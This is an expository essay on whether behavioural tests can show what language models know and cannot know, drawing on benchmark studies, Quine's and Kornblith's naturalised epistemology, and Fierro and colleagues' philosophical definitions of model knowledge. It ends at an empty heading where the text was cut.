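# Whether behavioural evaluation can establish what a learned AI system can and cannot know

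## The question and its terms

Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems know come in two main forms. The first is that a particular system knows something. An example is the claim that GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, knows how "in front of" and "behind" work, so it can tell from a description of a queue who stands ahead of whom. The second is that no system of a certain type, including those not yet built, has some kind of knowledge. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun making such a claim about language models. LeCun grants that they work well where reasoning is more or less symbol manipulation, but thinks "they're just never going to get there" on everyday matters that take a little common sense, and certainly on planning.

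The two claims need different kinds of support. Anyone who doubts the first can describe some queues to GPT-5, ask about them and mark the answers. People will disagree about how long the queues should be and whether right answers could come about in some other way, but the first step is fairly clear. LeCun's claim is harder to test because it covers future models as well as present ones, so support for it has to come at least partly from reasoning about what language models are. His own reason, given in 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, is that people get most of their knowledge by observing and interacting with the world, not through language.

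The question is how much behavioural tests can establish about what a learned AI system can and cannot know, and how much has to come from reasoning in advance. It is also an old question about knowledge in general, since naturalised epistemology treats the study of knowledge as part of empirical science. Answering either version requires some facts about how language models work and a few distinctions.

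### How a language model is made, used and tested

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reserves the term "large language model" for networks that use the transformer design and learn from a large body of text to interact with users in ordinary language. Training starts with the developers hiding a word for the network to predict. A program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022), LeCun said that the network scores every word in the dictionary, perhaps 100,000 of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a cat is chasing something in the kitchen, only a few words make sense, and "mouse" should score well. He was describing models that fill gaps, whereas the models behind today's chatbots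 predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it.

Developers then usually train the model further. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) explains that "reasoning" models typically train on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for answers that a program can check.

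A person or program uses the finished model by giving it a prompt, which is the text to continue. The network runs once (a "forward pass") and produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, those steps are its chain of thought, and later passes can draw on them. The weights ordinarily stay the same throughout, but the prompt can still change what the model does, for instance by including a few solved examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for this kind of learning at query time, alongside learning in training.

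Few people now use a model without surrounding software, called a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model, one that acts and adjusts to the results, as a model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools such as web browsers and code interpreters, and tracks the state of the task. This complicates claims about knowledge. If a model gets a long multiplication right because its harness ran a calculator program, the combined system can multiply, and the model can at least call a calculator.

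A benchmark is a standard test consisting of a fixed set of problems, usually with the desired answers, and a rule for scoring. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides such a test into a task, a dataset of instances, a metric that reduces the results to a number, and often a template that turns each instance into a prompt. It also separates the system under test (its architecture, weights and version) from the test conditions, which include the settings, the tools and the amount of computation the system may use. Strictly, a score applies only to the system under those conditions. Whether it is also evidence of a more general ability depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is supposed to measure. *Line Goes Up?* considers benchmark scores highly unsuitable as a measure of competence that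 carries over from one task to another.

The developers of a language model need tests to find out what it can do. A programmer can say what a payroll system does by pointing to its instructions. The developers of a language model write the training procedure, choose the data and decide the size of the network, but they do not write the model's abilities. Those arise in the weights, which is what makes it a learned system. The model is trained only to predict the next token, and nothing in that task specifies whether it will be able to translate Welsh or keep track of a queue. Carro and colleagues note that one definition of capability evaluation covers unplanned and emerging capabilities as well as planned ones.

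*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) responds to a related objection, that nothing a next-token predictor writes should surprise anyone because it only produces plausible text. In its experiments, the models' stated confidence and the length of their explanations changed systematically with the variable the experimenters manipulated, and these changes differed between models. The paper does not claim that the models have beliefs. It argues that "next-token prediction" describes the mechanism, but that nobody could have derived these results from that description without running the experiment.

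### A priori and empirical

In this report, an a priori claim is one that a person can establish without testing the trained system, by reasoning from definitions, proofs or a known design. An empirical claim rests on observation of the system. Philosophers often define "a priori" more strictly and would count knowledge of a machine's design as empirical. The looser sense suits learned systems better because the practical issue is what one can say about a system before testing it.

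Definitions are the easiest source of a priori results. If someone defines understanding so that it requires living neurons, then no silicon computer understands anything, and there is no need to test one. Millière and Rathkopf point out that this impossibility is logical, not empirical. They recommend leaving physical implementation out of the definition of a competence, so that evidence can answer whether a model has it.

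Proofs are more informative. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single forward pass, and that each additional step of generated text in theory extends what they can express. Some simpler limits follow from a system's design. For example, a model that takes in only text will not recognise a bear in front of it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts this, then asks the harder question of whether there are any a priori constraints on what a system could learn from language. Its answer is optimistic, holding that a language model could in principle acquire a mastery of language similar to a person's.

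Both kinds of ground are often needed. For example, a theorem about transformers that answer in one pass applies to a particular product only if that product is a transformer and answers in one pass, which someone has to check.

Behavioural evaluation judges a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, as in a benchmark or a conversation with a sceptical user. Mechanistic interpretability is also empirical, but it draws its evidence from the representations and computations inside a trained network, not from behaviour.

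### Competence and performance

Performance is how well someone does on a given task on a given occasion, while competence is the underlying capacity. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf introduce it with the examples of a student who cheats, who can pass an examination without knowing the subject, and a student who knows the subject well but can fail from nerves. A test result therefore doesn't prove that someone has or lacks competence.

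In the distinction between performance and competence, competence is usually described as internal knowledge, which would beg the question if the issue is whether language models know anything. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define both terms without the word "knowledge". They define performance as the degree to which a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. It is difficult to say what "ideal" may include, and that problem belongs to the philosophical analysis of ability.

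Nerves are an example of an auxiliary factor, something outside the competence being tested that changes performance on the test. Language models presumably do not get nervous, but other auxiliary factors affect them. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested whether models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. In one, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two strings, without asking it a question. Comparing the probabilities gave different and often better results. The explicit question requires the extra skill of judging sentences, which a system could lack while still tracking subject-verb agreement perfectly well, as many native speakers do.

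Researchers distinguish performance from competence in different ways. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, ranks testing methods by how close they come to competence. It puts explicit questions at the performance end, comparisons of probability in the middle, and analysis of the network's internal activity at the competence end, treating that analysis as a direct measure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a capacity to succeed, and on that definition internal activity is one more kind of evidence about it. The rest of this report uses their definition.

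### Four questions in one

"Can it know?" combines at least four questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones. Reasoning about the order of a queue can serve as an example for all of them, because *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations up to 1,024 long.

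Even the question of what a model shows now has no simple yes-or-no answer. Up to a length of 128, GPT-5 and the slightly older GPT-4.1 both answered at least 94.0% of the original questions correctly. At 1,024, they answered 76.0% and 77.5% correctly. The researchers also examined answers in pairs. For GPT-4.1, the share of pairs with both answers right fell from 97.0% at length 4 to 56.8% at length 1,024, a much steeper drop than in plain accuracy. The researchers conclude that performance is reasonably good over a bounded range but clearly fails their standard for competence across the full range.

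The same model might score differently under better elicitation, which is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A tester could have GPT-5 write down the whole queue in order before it answers, or allow it a longer chain of thought. Either change might alter the score without altering the weights. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who cannot do a sum in her head but does it at once with pen and paper. They cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which allowing a model more "thinking" tokens improved its results on hard mathematics and science problems. The tester could also let the model write a short program to sort the queue, but the harness would then contribute to the success, and the tester should include that in any claim about the result.

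One question is what the model could learn with more training. Suppose that OpenAI trained GPT-5 further on thousands of very long queues and the errors went away. This would show that the network could acquire the ability, but would not by itself show that GPT-5 had it beforehand. The boundary between learning and elicitation is blurred, though, because a little further training may only bring out an ability that is already there. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case from work by Nanda and colleagues on small transformers that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). A network could already contain a general method for the sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Performance improved once later training had removed those answers.

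The question may also be what no system of GPT-5's type could learn. GPT-5 is then only one example, and the answer depends heavily on the type. In the same test, two smaller GPT models and Qwen3.5-27B got worse between lengths 4 and 8. Qwen's paired answers were both right or both wrong 95.0% of the time at length 4 and 79.0% at length 8. A tester who had seen only those three models and concluded that language models cannot follow a queue of more than a few people would have been wrong about GPT-5. A proof that covered this problem and this type of system could do better, but a proof about transformers that answer in a single pass doesn't show what they can do when they write out the steps.

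The wording of such claims also tends to shift. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that "just training on text" will never lead to human-level intelligence. This is narrower than a claim about all language models, because van Duijn and colleagues, like many others, also use the term for systems that process images.

### What "can" and "cannot" need

To claim that a system can do something is to claim that it succeeds under at least one set of conditions that the question allows. A good demonstration supports the claim, and failures under other conditions do not refute it. The evaluator must rule out lucky guesses and answers memorised from the training data, since either can let a model pass without having the ability being tested.

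A claim that a system cannot do something covers every set of conditions the question allows, but each failed test covers only one. If the question is what GPT-5 shows now, with one form of prompt and one harness, testers can sample enough queues to estimate how often it fails. Nobody can try every prompt, let alone every course of training, and a claim about a whole type of system has to cover systems that mostly do not exist. The wider the question, the more a "cannot" has to rest on something other than a count of failures, such as a proof or an explanation of the failures that gives a reason to expect them everywhere.

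For a fixed task and a fixed standard of success, the answers also constrain one another. If GPT-5 already follows queues of 128 people, then better elicitation can bring this out, a system with its training can learn to do it, and at least one language model can do it. If no language model could follow a queue of a million, then GPT-5 cannot. But GPT-5's errors at 1,024 people do not establish a limit on language models in general, and what some language model could learn does not establish what GPT-5 knows.

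## Knowledge as a natural phenomenon

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how anyone gets it and how far it can reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* lists four features of traditional epistemology. Traditional epistemologists reason strictly a priori, without relying on observation, and they treat their subject as independent of the sciences. They ask what people ought to believe as well as what people do believe. They also try to answer the sceptic, who doubts that anyone knows much. Naturalists reject or weaken at least one of these features. John Locke and David Hume based their accounts of knowledge on observations of how the mind works, but the modern debate over naturalism starts with a paper by the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

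### Quine on the failure of foundations

In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) starts from philosophers' attempt to found science on immediate sense experience, which they hoped would be firmer than science itself. Quine thinks this project has failed. He splits it into a conceptual task, explaining what statements about physical things mean in terms of experience, and a doctrinal task, proving those statements from experience.

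He takes the split from mathematics. Philosophers had hoped to define every mathematical concept in terms of logic and then derive every theorem from obvious logical truths. But mathematics reduces only to logic together with set theory, the theory of collections. The axioms of set theory are less obvious than most of the theorems derived from them, so the reduction does not explain how mathematical certainty is possible.

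In the study of nature, the doctrinal task failed early. Hume identified physical bodies with sense impressions, so a statement about the apple in front of him became a statement about his impressions, and he could hardly be wrong about those. But this did not justify "all apples have pips" or "this apple will be here tomorrow". Even a modest generalisation covers more cases than the speaker has observed, so it does not follow from the observations. Quine thought nobody had got further than Hume on this.

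Philosophers made more progress on the conceptual task. Jeremy Bentham realised that one can explain a word by translating the whole sentences in which it occurs, without finding an object for the word to stand for. Bertrand Russell planned to use this idea and set theory to construct the external world out of sense data, and Rudolf Carnap came nearest to doing so in 1928. By then nobody expected certainty from it. A complete translation would still have been a great achievement, because it would have shown that scientists could in principle replace all talk of bodies with talk of experiences, logic and sets.

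Carnap did not produce a translation, however. At the crucial step, he assigned sensory qualities to positions in space and time so as to satisfy a list of requirements as well as possible, and planned to revise the assignments as experience grew. This procedure may be sensible, but it doesn't show how to translate a sentence about an apple into one about experiences. By 1936 Carnap had settled for "reduction forms", which state some of what a sentence implies and some of what implies it, but generally don't provide an equivalent sentence.

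Quine's explanation is that a typical statement about the world has no consequences for experience on its own. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge, opens the door and sees none, the belief may be false, but the milk may also be behind the juice, or the fridge bulb may have burned out. The observation counts against a group of beliefs without showing which of them to drop. If only large parts of a theory have consequences for experience, then nobody could translate science into statements about experience one sentence at a time.

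Quine proposes to "settle for psychology" and treat epistemology, "or something like it", as a chapter of psychology. A person receives stimulation, such as patterns of light on the retina, and in time produces a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. The description goes far beyond the stimulation, and psychologists can study how the person gets from one to the other. Epistemology keeps some of its old purpose, since Quine still wants to know how evidence relates to theory and how far theory goes beyond the evidence. But the investigator may now use any scientific finding that helps.

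Treating knowledge as a natural phenomenon changes what counts as observation. Traditional epistemology had to start from conscious experience because it aimed to justify people's beliefs by steps they could be aware of. Quine starts from the stimulation of the sense organs and lets consciousness "fall where it may". He defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "It's raining" would roughly qualify, while "That's an X-ray tube" qualifies only in a community of physicists. An investigator can apply this definition by watching what people assent to, without first settling what they experience.

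A fair objection to this argument is that by 1969 most epistemologists had already given up on certainty. Many were busy defining "knows" and testing the definitions against imaginary cases, and Carnap's failure is no reason to stop doing that. Hilary Kornblith, a later naturalist, replies that the less demanding versions of the old project have also failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the more philosophers relax their standards to fit what people already believe, the less they learn about knowledge and the less useful advice they can give. His reply rests on the project's poor track record, which those who favour such definitions can dispute. Quine gives good reason to use science without waiting for philosophers to certify it, but a naturalist needs another argument to show that analysing the concept of knowledge is a mistake.

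### Three versions of naturalism

Readers have usually taken Quine to recommend replacement naturalism, the view that empirical psychology should replace epistemology. Researchers would study how people form beliefs and would stop asking whether those beliefs are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalized Epistemology* separately treats two milder positions that are also called naturalism.

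Cooperative naturalists keep the philosophical questions and use scientific results to help answer them. For example, a philosopher might say that people ought to check each new belief for consistency with all their others. If psychologists find that no one could do this, it is hard to blame anyone for not doing it.

Substantive naturalism tries to explain what knowledge or justification is using only natural facts, such as causes and frequencies, without leaving terms like "good reasons" unexplained. The best-known example is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. By this standard, a belief formed by looking at a nearby object in good light is justified, and a belief formed by wishful thinking is not, whatever the believer can say in its defence.

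One person can hold more than one of these views. Alvin Goldman, who did much to develop reliabilism, first analyses the concept of justification from the armchair and finds that reliability is central to it. He then asks psychologists which mental processes are reliable. Kornblith is also a reliabilist, but he wants an epistemology that is "empirical all the way down".

### Kornblith's argument

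Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, holds that epistemologists should study knowledge itself and not the concept of knowledge. He compares the epistemologist to someone who collects clear examples of an interesting stone to find out what they have in common. Some of the samples may turn out to be a different mineral. The collector's initial idea of the stone may also be incomplete or wrong, but this does little harm because he is studying whatever most of the samples are made of. Chemists, for example, could investigate gold without first clarifying the popular notion of it.

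Kornblith thinks people's intuitions about knowledge can be wrong in the same way. Descartes believed that knowledge required certainty because he thought the sciences could achieve nothing lasting without it. Scientists then achieved a great deal without certainty, and hardly anyone now shares his intuition. Kornblith sees this change as an indirect result of experience, although most people now find it obvious that one can know something without being certain of it.

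The first premise of the main argument is that cognitive ethologists, who study intelligent behaviour in animals, attribute beliefs and knowledge to those animals. Roth, in his review *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, picks out two of Kornblith's cases: ravens distract a hawk to steal its egg, and piping plovers lure predators away from their nests. Kornblith maintains that scientists need to attribute beliefs and knowledge to say what such behaviours have in common. A plover may move in many ways while leading a predator off, and a list of the movements would leave out what makes them instances of one behaviour.

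Kornblith's next premise is that attributing knowledge to animals helps to explain things. In his abstract of the relevant chapter, *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), he insists that talk of animal knowledge is more than a manner of speaking and has a causal and explanatory role. He grants that belief is enough for some explanations. A raven that wants an egg and believes the hawk is looking elsewhere will approach the nest in the same way whether or not the belief is true. But ethologists also want to explain why ravens as a species have the capacities they have, which requires explaining how ravens manage to act successfully in their environment. Kornblith argues that belief alone cannot explain this, even when it happens to be true. The explanation has to mention a capacity that regularly produces true beliefs in that environment, because such a capacity could persist over generations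 by helping ravens to survive.

From this, Kornblith concludes that knowledge is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. He thinks of a natural kind as a cluster of properties that support one another and stay together when outside conditions change, so an investigator who finds some of them can predict others. Natural selection favours ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce truths, and this keeps together an animal's information-gathering, true beliefs and successful behaviour. Knowledge, on this view, is reliably produced true belief. Kornblith calls it an "ecological" kind because it concerns the fit between an animal and its environment. A way of spotting predators might give a plover knowledge on an open beach but fail badly in a zoo.

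If knowledge is a natural kind, people find out what it is and which creatures have it by studying the creatures. Kornblith treats his own premise as an empirical claim, and he accepts that the things people call knowledge could have turned out to have nothing deep in common.

### Whether anything remains of "ought"

The best-known objection comes from Kim (1988), who argues against Quine in *What is "naturalized epistemology"?*. Light reaching the retina may cause someone to believe that there is a table in the room, but Kim thinks that studying this process is not epistemology if we no longer ask whether the person has good grounds for the belief. He argues that without a normative concept of justification, a standard for which beliefs are good ones to hold, we lose the concept of knowledge too, because justification is part of what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. He adds that nobody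 can attribute beliefs to anything without a norm of rationality, roughly because an observer works out what a person believes by assuming that the person does what would make sense given those beliefs.

In later work Quine said he had never meant to drop norms. He described normative epistemology as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". An engineer who says a bridge ought to have thicker cables means that it may fall down otherwise. In the same way, a statistician can tell a gambler who wants to predict correctly not to expect red after a run of black. Bo Chen, who defends Quine, thinks the charge that Quine left out norms comes largely from misreading him.

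The engineering reply depends on the assumption that truth is the goal. The philosopher Stephen Stich, who calls his view pragmatist, denies that truth has any special status and counts reasoning as good if it gets people whatever they value. Kornblith answers that even someone who cares only about being happy has to work out what would make her happy and how to get it, and she will do this badly if her ways of forming beliefs are unreliable. Anyone with any goals therefore has a reason to want reliable faculties. Some philosophers hold that the norms of belief bind every rational being regardless of what it wants, and they will find Kornblith's grounding for those norms too dependent on people having desires.

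Kim's objection seems strong against Quine's 1969 paper read by itself, because Quine says little there about how anyone ought to think. It seems weaker against Kornblith, because a belief can fail his standard of reliability and so not count as knowledge. Kim's point about attributing beliefs still applies to both in a milder form, since anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour, whether a raven's or a person's, assumes something about how believers act.

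### Circularity

Using science to show that science is a source of knowledge seems to assume the conclusion. Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity" in answering the sceptic this way.

Quine replies that the circle matters only to someone who hopes to derive science from something outside it. He has given up that hope and wants to understand science as a process in the world, though he expects this understanding to be no more secure than science itself. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it. Quine also accepts that science and epistemology contain each other. Epistemology is part of science, but science is also part of what epistemology studies, because the scientists who study how people build theories from stimulation built their own theories from the same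 sort of stimulation.

Using a method to examine itself can also reveal the method's flaws. Psychologists, for example, had to use their eyes to discover visual illusions. This will not satisfy a sceptic who grants nothing at the outset, and Kornblith regards trying to satisfy one as a dead end. The sceptic's problem also differs from the question of which creatures know which things, because anyone who asks whether plovers know where a fox is looking already accepts that plovers and foxes exist.

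George Bealer makes the related charge that naturalists undermine themselves. They say that only experience and observation count as evidence, yet like other philosophers they test their theories against intuitions about cases, which Bealer takes to be a priori. Kornblith replies that these intuitions are like the stone collector's early judgements, which seem immediate but draw on background beliefs learned from experience, and which lose weight as theory improves. Laurence BonJour similarly thinks that reasoning is legitimate only if its rules of inference have a priori support. Kornblith answers that a rule is legitimate if it is reliable, whether or not anyone can tell this by reflection. He adds that a rule with excellent a priori support may be useless in practice because it takes too much computation.

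### Whether ethologists need knowledge

Roth, himself a naturalist, doubts Kornblith's central argument. He asks what anyone gains by saying that the ravens know something, since an observer who has noticed that "ravens do things like this" can predict that they will go for the egg. Roth also suspects that once Kornblith attributes successful behaviour to knowledge, true belief simply follows from his definitions, because he defines knowledge in terms of reliability and reliability in terms of truth.

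Kornblith's argument depends on the difference between explaining one theft and explaining a capacity. A true belief, however the raven came by it, may be enough to explain one stolen egg, but it does not explain why a species keeps getting such things right. This shows that ethologists need more than true belief, though it is less clear that they need to add knowledge to their explanation. They could simply say that ravens have a reliable capacity for forming beliefs about where hawks are looking. Kornblith would reply that this is knowledge, and that it is what people were talking about all along when they used the word.

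Goldman doubts that ethology could establish what knowledge is. Someone might investigate many real phenomena under the name "knowledge", including true belief, justified belief and reliably produced true belief. To pick one of them, he argues, the epistemologist must consult people's judgements about which cases count as knowing, which is the traditional method that Kornblith wanted to demote. Kornblith can reply that the clear cases determine what is being studied, and that researchers can then choose between the candidates by their explanatory success. But people have to recognise the clear cases somehow, so their ordinary concept of knowledge still helps determine what is studied.

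Roth has another objection to calling knowledge a natural kind. Samples of water share a molecular structure, but reliable systems need not share any physical feature, and an observer can identify them only after seeing how well they perform. Kornblith defines knowledge by the relation between an animal and its surroundings. He does not claim that reliable systems share a physical feature, and he says that beliefs need not form a single physical kind. Ecologists find "predator" a useful category, although spiders and sharks are built differently. Whether such a category counts as a natural kind depends partly on how strictly one defines the term.

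Much of Kornblith's position survives even if Roth and Goldman are right. If knowledge is not a natural kind, and philosophers need the ordinary concept to decide what to look for, it is still an empirical question whether ravens can reliably tell where a hawk is looking, and reflecting on the word "know" will not answer it.

### Method for any knower

A naturalist like Kornblith decides whether a creature can or cannot know something by asking whether it has a process that forms beliefs on the matter and whether that process tends to produce true beliefs in the creature's environment. A limit on knowledge that comes only from a definition may be in the wrong place. For example, if knowledge required certainty, as Descartes demanded, physicists would know hardly any physics.

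Such an inquiry usually starts with behaviour, but it need not stop there. People first noticed gold by its colour and malleability, and only later found the underlying properties responsible for them. *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, a review of one of Kornblith's later books, gives an example closer to knowledge. A visitor hit by one marine iguana's sneeze will conclude that marine iguanas can do that, and will keep out of range of the next one. The same visitor, after seeing Barack Obama at Heathrow once, will not expect to find him there every time. Watching the visitor would reveal this difference but not explain it. Kornblith looks for the explanation in the visitor's cognitive mechanisms. He thinks inference, like perception, gives people knowledge because true assumptions about the environment are already built into the system.

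Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter, using only what the speakers say and the circumstances in which they say it. He argued that many different translations would fit all of this behavioural evidence, and concluded that there is no fact about which one is right. He did not conclude that the linguist should look inside the speakers' heads, but an investigator who thinks that something there could settle the question has good reason to look.

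On this approach, researchers cannot rule out knowledge in language models just by analysing the concept, or establish it just by pointing to fluent answers. They can use test results, facts about a model's training and measurements of its internal activity. They can also use proofs and known facts about its design, because Kornblith objects to philosophers trying to discover what knowledge is by reflection, and he wants them to use evidence about how systems work. His own account concerns animals whose capacities natural selection has shaped, so researchers would also need to investigate whether it applies to trained networks.

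## What it would be for a language model to know something

Anyone who tests what a language model knows has to decide which results count as knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) say that computer scientists have mostly relied on intuition. Researchers commonly turn a database entry into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and say that the model knows the fact if it fills in "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and restated each as a condition that a model could meet or fail. All five concern knowing that something is true, rather than knowing how to do something.

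### Definitions that outputs can test

Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. He excludes lucky guesses because a guess is not a belief, and he thinks a belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a statement *p* if it has high confidence in *p* compared with the alternatives. Their stricter notion, "belief+", also requires the model to believe every *q* that follows from *p* and no *q* that implies *p* is false. On this definition, a model knows *p* if *p* is true and the model believes+ it.

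Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with "Platypuses are mammals" as *p*. Its output included the claims that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. If platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, platypuses are not mammals. The researchers therefore conclude that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

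This seems harsh. People say "birds fly" without forgetting penguins, and when Llama-3 had to explain itself step by step, it said that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that do lay eggs. A tester could ask whether it had meant all mammals. Still, the example shows how outputs bear on the definition. A single real contradiction is enough for the model to fail, but no finite test can show that it passes, because every statement has infinitely many consequences. People have the same difficulty, since anyone who believed+ the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Fierro and colleagues sensibly suggest testing a large sample of consequences, and the definition needs no other kind of evidence.

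A more relaxed definition, which they take from J. L. Austin, counts a belief as knowledge if it leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. Formally, the model must believe *p*, and when *q* follows from *p*, the probability that it also believes *q* must exceed some threshold, such as 0.95. They think Llama-3 meets this definition for platypuses, since most mammals don't lay eggs. One might reply that egg-laying is highly relevant to platypuses. The verdict depends on which questions the tester counts as relevant, but once the tester has fixed those and the threshold, sampling the model's answers can show whether it meets the threshold.

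Researchers who edit facts in models already run tests like this. After changing a model's answer about which team Lionel Messi plays for, they check whether its answers about his league and country of residence fit the new team.

### Definitions that ask where a belief came from

Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues attribute this definition to Robert Nozick, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) credits him with a different condition, sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe *p* if *p* were false. For a model, Fierro and colleagues take justification to mean that the model can provide a rationale for *p*, perhaps with special methods. Llama-3's step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals qualifies once someone has checked the steps.

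Outputs can show that a model is able to write a good rationale, but they are weaker evidence that the rationale had anything to do with its belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then believes it is dangerous because she sees a black cat cross the street. Her belief does not rest on the good reasons available to her, though she might still recite them if asked. To show that a model's answer rests on its reasons, a researcher has to find out how the model produced the answer. Fierro and colleagues also suggest tracing answers to the training text, which cannot be done from outputs alone. A reliabilist, who asks only whether the process tends to produce true beliefs, can learn more from error rates, but still has to decide which answers came from the same process.

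Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, in which a person reaches the truth because they aim at it. Fierro and colleagues require that whatever causes the model to believe *p* be "motivated only by truthfulness". A model that answers "Berlin" because it aims at the truth gives the same answer as one that repeats what most people write. A tester can ask about popular misconceptions, where the two should differ, although a model may also have learned the popular corrections. Fierro and colleagues describe work by Biran and others that discards any fact a model can predict without using crucial parts of the question. This catches some guesses, but they think that catching the rest requires examining the inside of the model more closely.

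Ernest Sosa's version of the virtue approach is less demanding because it doesn't require a motive. He compares a believer to an archer. If one gust of wind blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief "apt" if it is true because of the believer's skill, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief. A tester can therefore learn a lot about whether a model's correct answers come from skill by varying the questions and checking whether it still gets them right.

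The last definition starts from Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by requiring that *p* be in the model's "knowledge bank". If the bank is just whatever the model says, its outputs trivially show what it knows, but it also counts as knowing every falsehood it asserts. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition in this form. If the bank is a separate component of the network, researchers have to look inside the network for it, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found one.

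According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson regards knowledge as the most general mental state that a person can have only towards truths, which is not close to either version. He recalls that after a talk he attended in 1994, one professor said he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right that knowledge is unanalysable, and a professor of English wondered why it needed a paper to show that knowing is a mental state. For a language model, the English professor's question is the hard one, because someone first has to decide whether the model has mental states at all.

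### What the respondents preferred

Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate informal statements of these definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). They recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and contacts at other universities, for a questionnaire meant to take at most five minutes. They report 100 respondents in the abstract but 105 in the body of the paper. Of the 105, 50.4% (about 53) called themselves philosophers, 36.2% (about 38) computer scientists and 2.3% both. The survey's percentages are rough because these groups were small and made up of volunteers.

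The virtue definition had the most support overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. Among philosophers, 49% disagreed with plain true belief, while 52% of computer scientists agreed with it. The prediction definition drew disagreement from 60% of philosophers, while 36% of computer scientists disagreed and 31% agreed. Most respondents in both groups rejected the knowledge bank definition (84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists). Respondents were not rating the formal definitions, because the questionnaire omitted the requirement that believers accept everything that follows from their beliefs, and it used the word "useful" for the prediction definition.

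In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 54% of philosophers said language models do not know things now, and 11% said they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More computer scientists thought models could know things in theory, with 55% saying yes and 21% no, while 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% no. Fierro and colleagues conclude that most scholars think models have the potential to know in some sense. This is fair for the computer scientists, but more philosophers said no than yes, and over 40% chose neither.

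### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Philosophers developed all five definitions with people in mind. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul instead propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which consists in generating the next token successfully within some domain of tasks. Goddu, Noë and Thompson describe and reject this proposal in *LLMs don't know anything*. Yildirim and Paul contrast instrumental knowledge with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and suggest that models could build some worldly knowledge from the instrumental kind. Suitable outputs are evidence that a model has inferred the structure of a task, and that structure may reflect causes and objects in the real world. For example, a model that answers questions about queues may have worked out that if Ann is ahead of Bob and Bob is ahead of Carl, then Ann is ahead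 of Carl. Saying that the model knows anything about people standing in line is a further step, and Yildirim and Paul admit that a step of this kind takes "a leap of faith".

Behaviour can test for instrumental knowledge directly, because having this knowledge consists in succeeding at tasks. Whether a model has worldly knowledge depends on what produces that success, so its outputs are only indirect evidence.

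Goddu and colleagues object to Yildirim and Paul's use of the word "instrumental". Psychologists use it for what humans and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. A model that learns to predict fixed text doesn't learn this way. The comparison is closer for reinforcement learning, where the rewards depend on the model's own answers. But Yildirim and Paul could choose another word and keep most of their proposal.

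### A reference book

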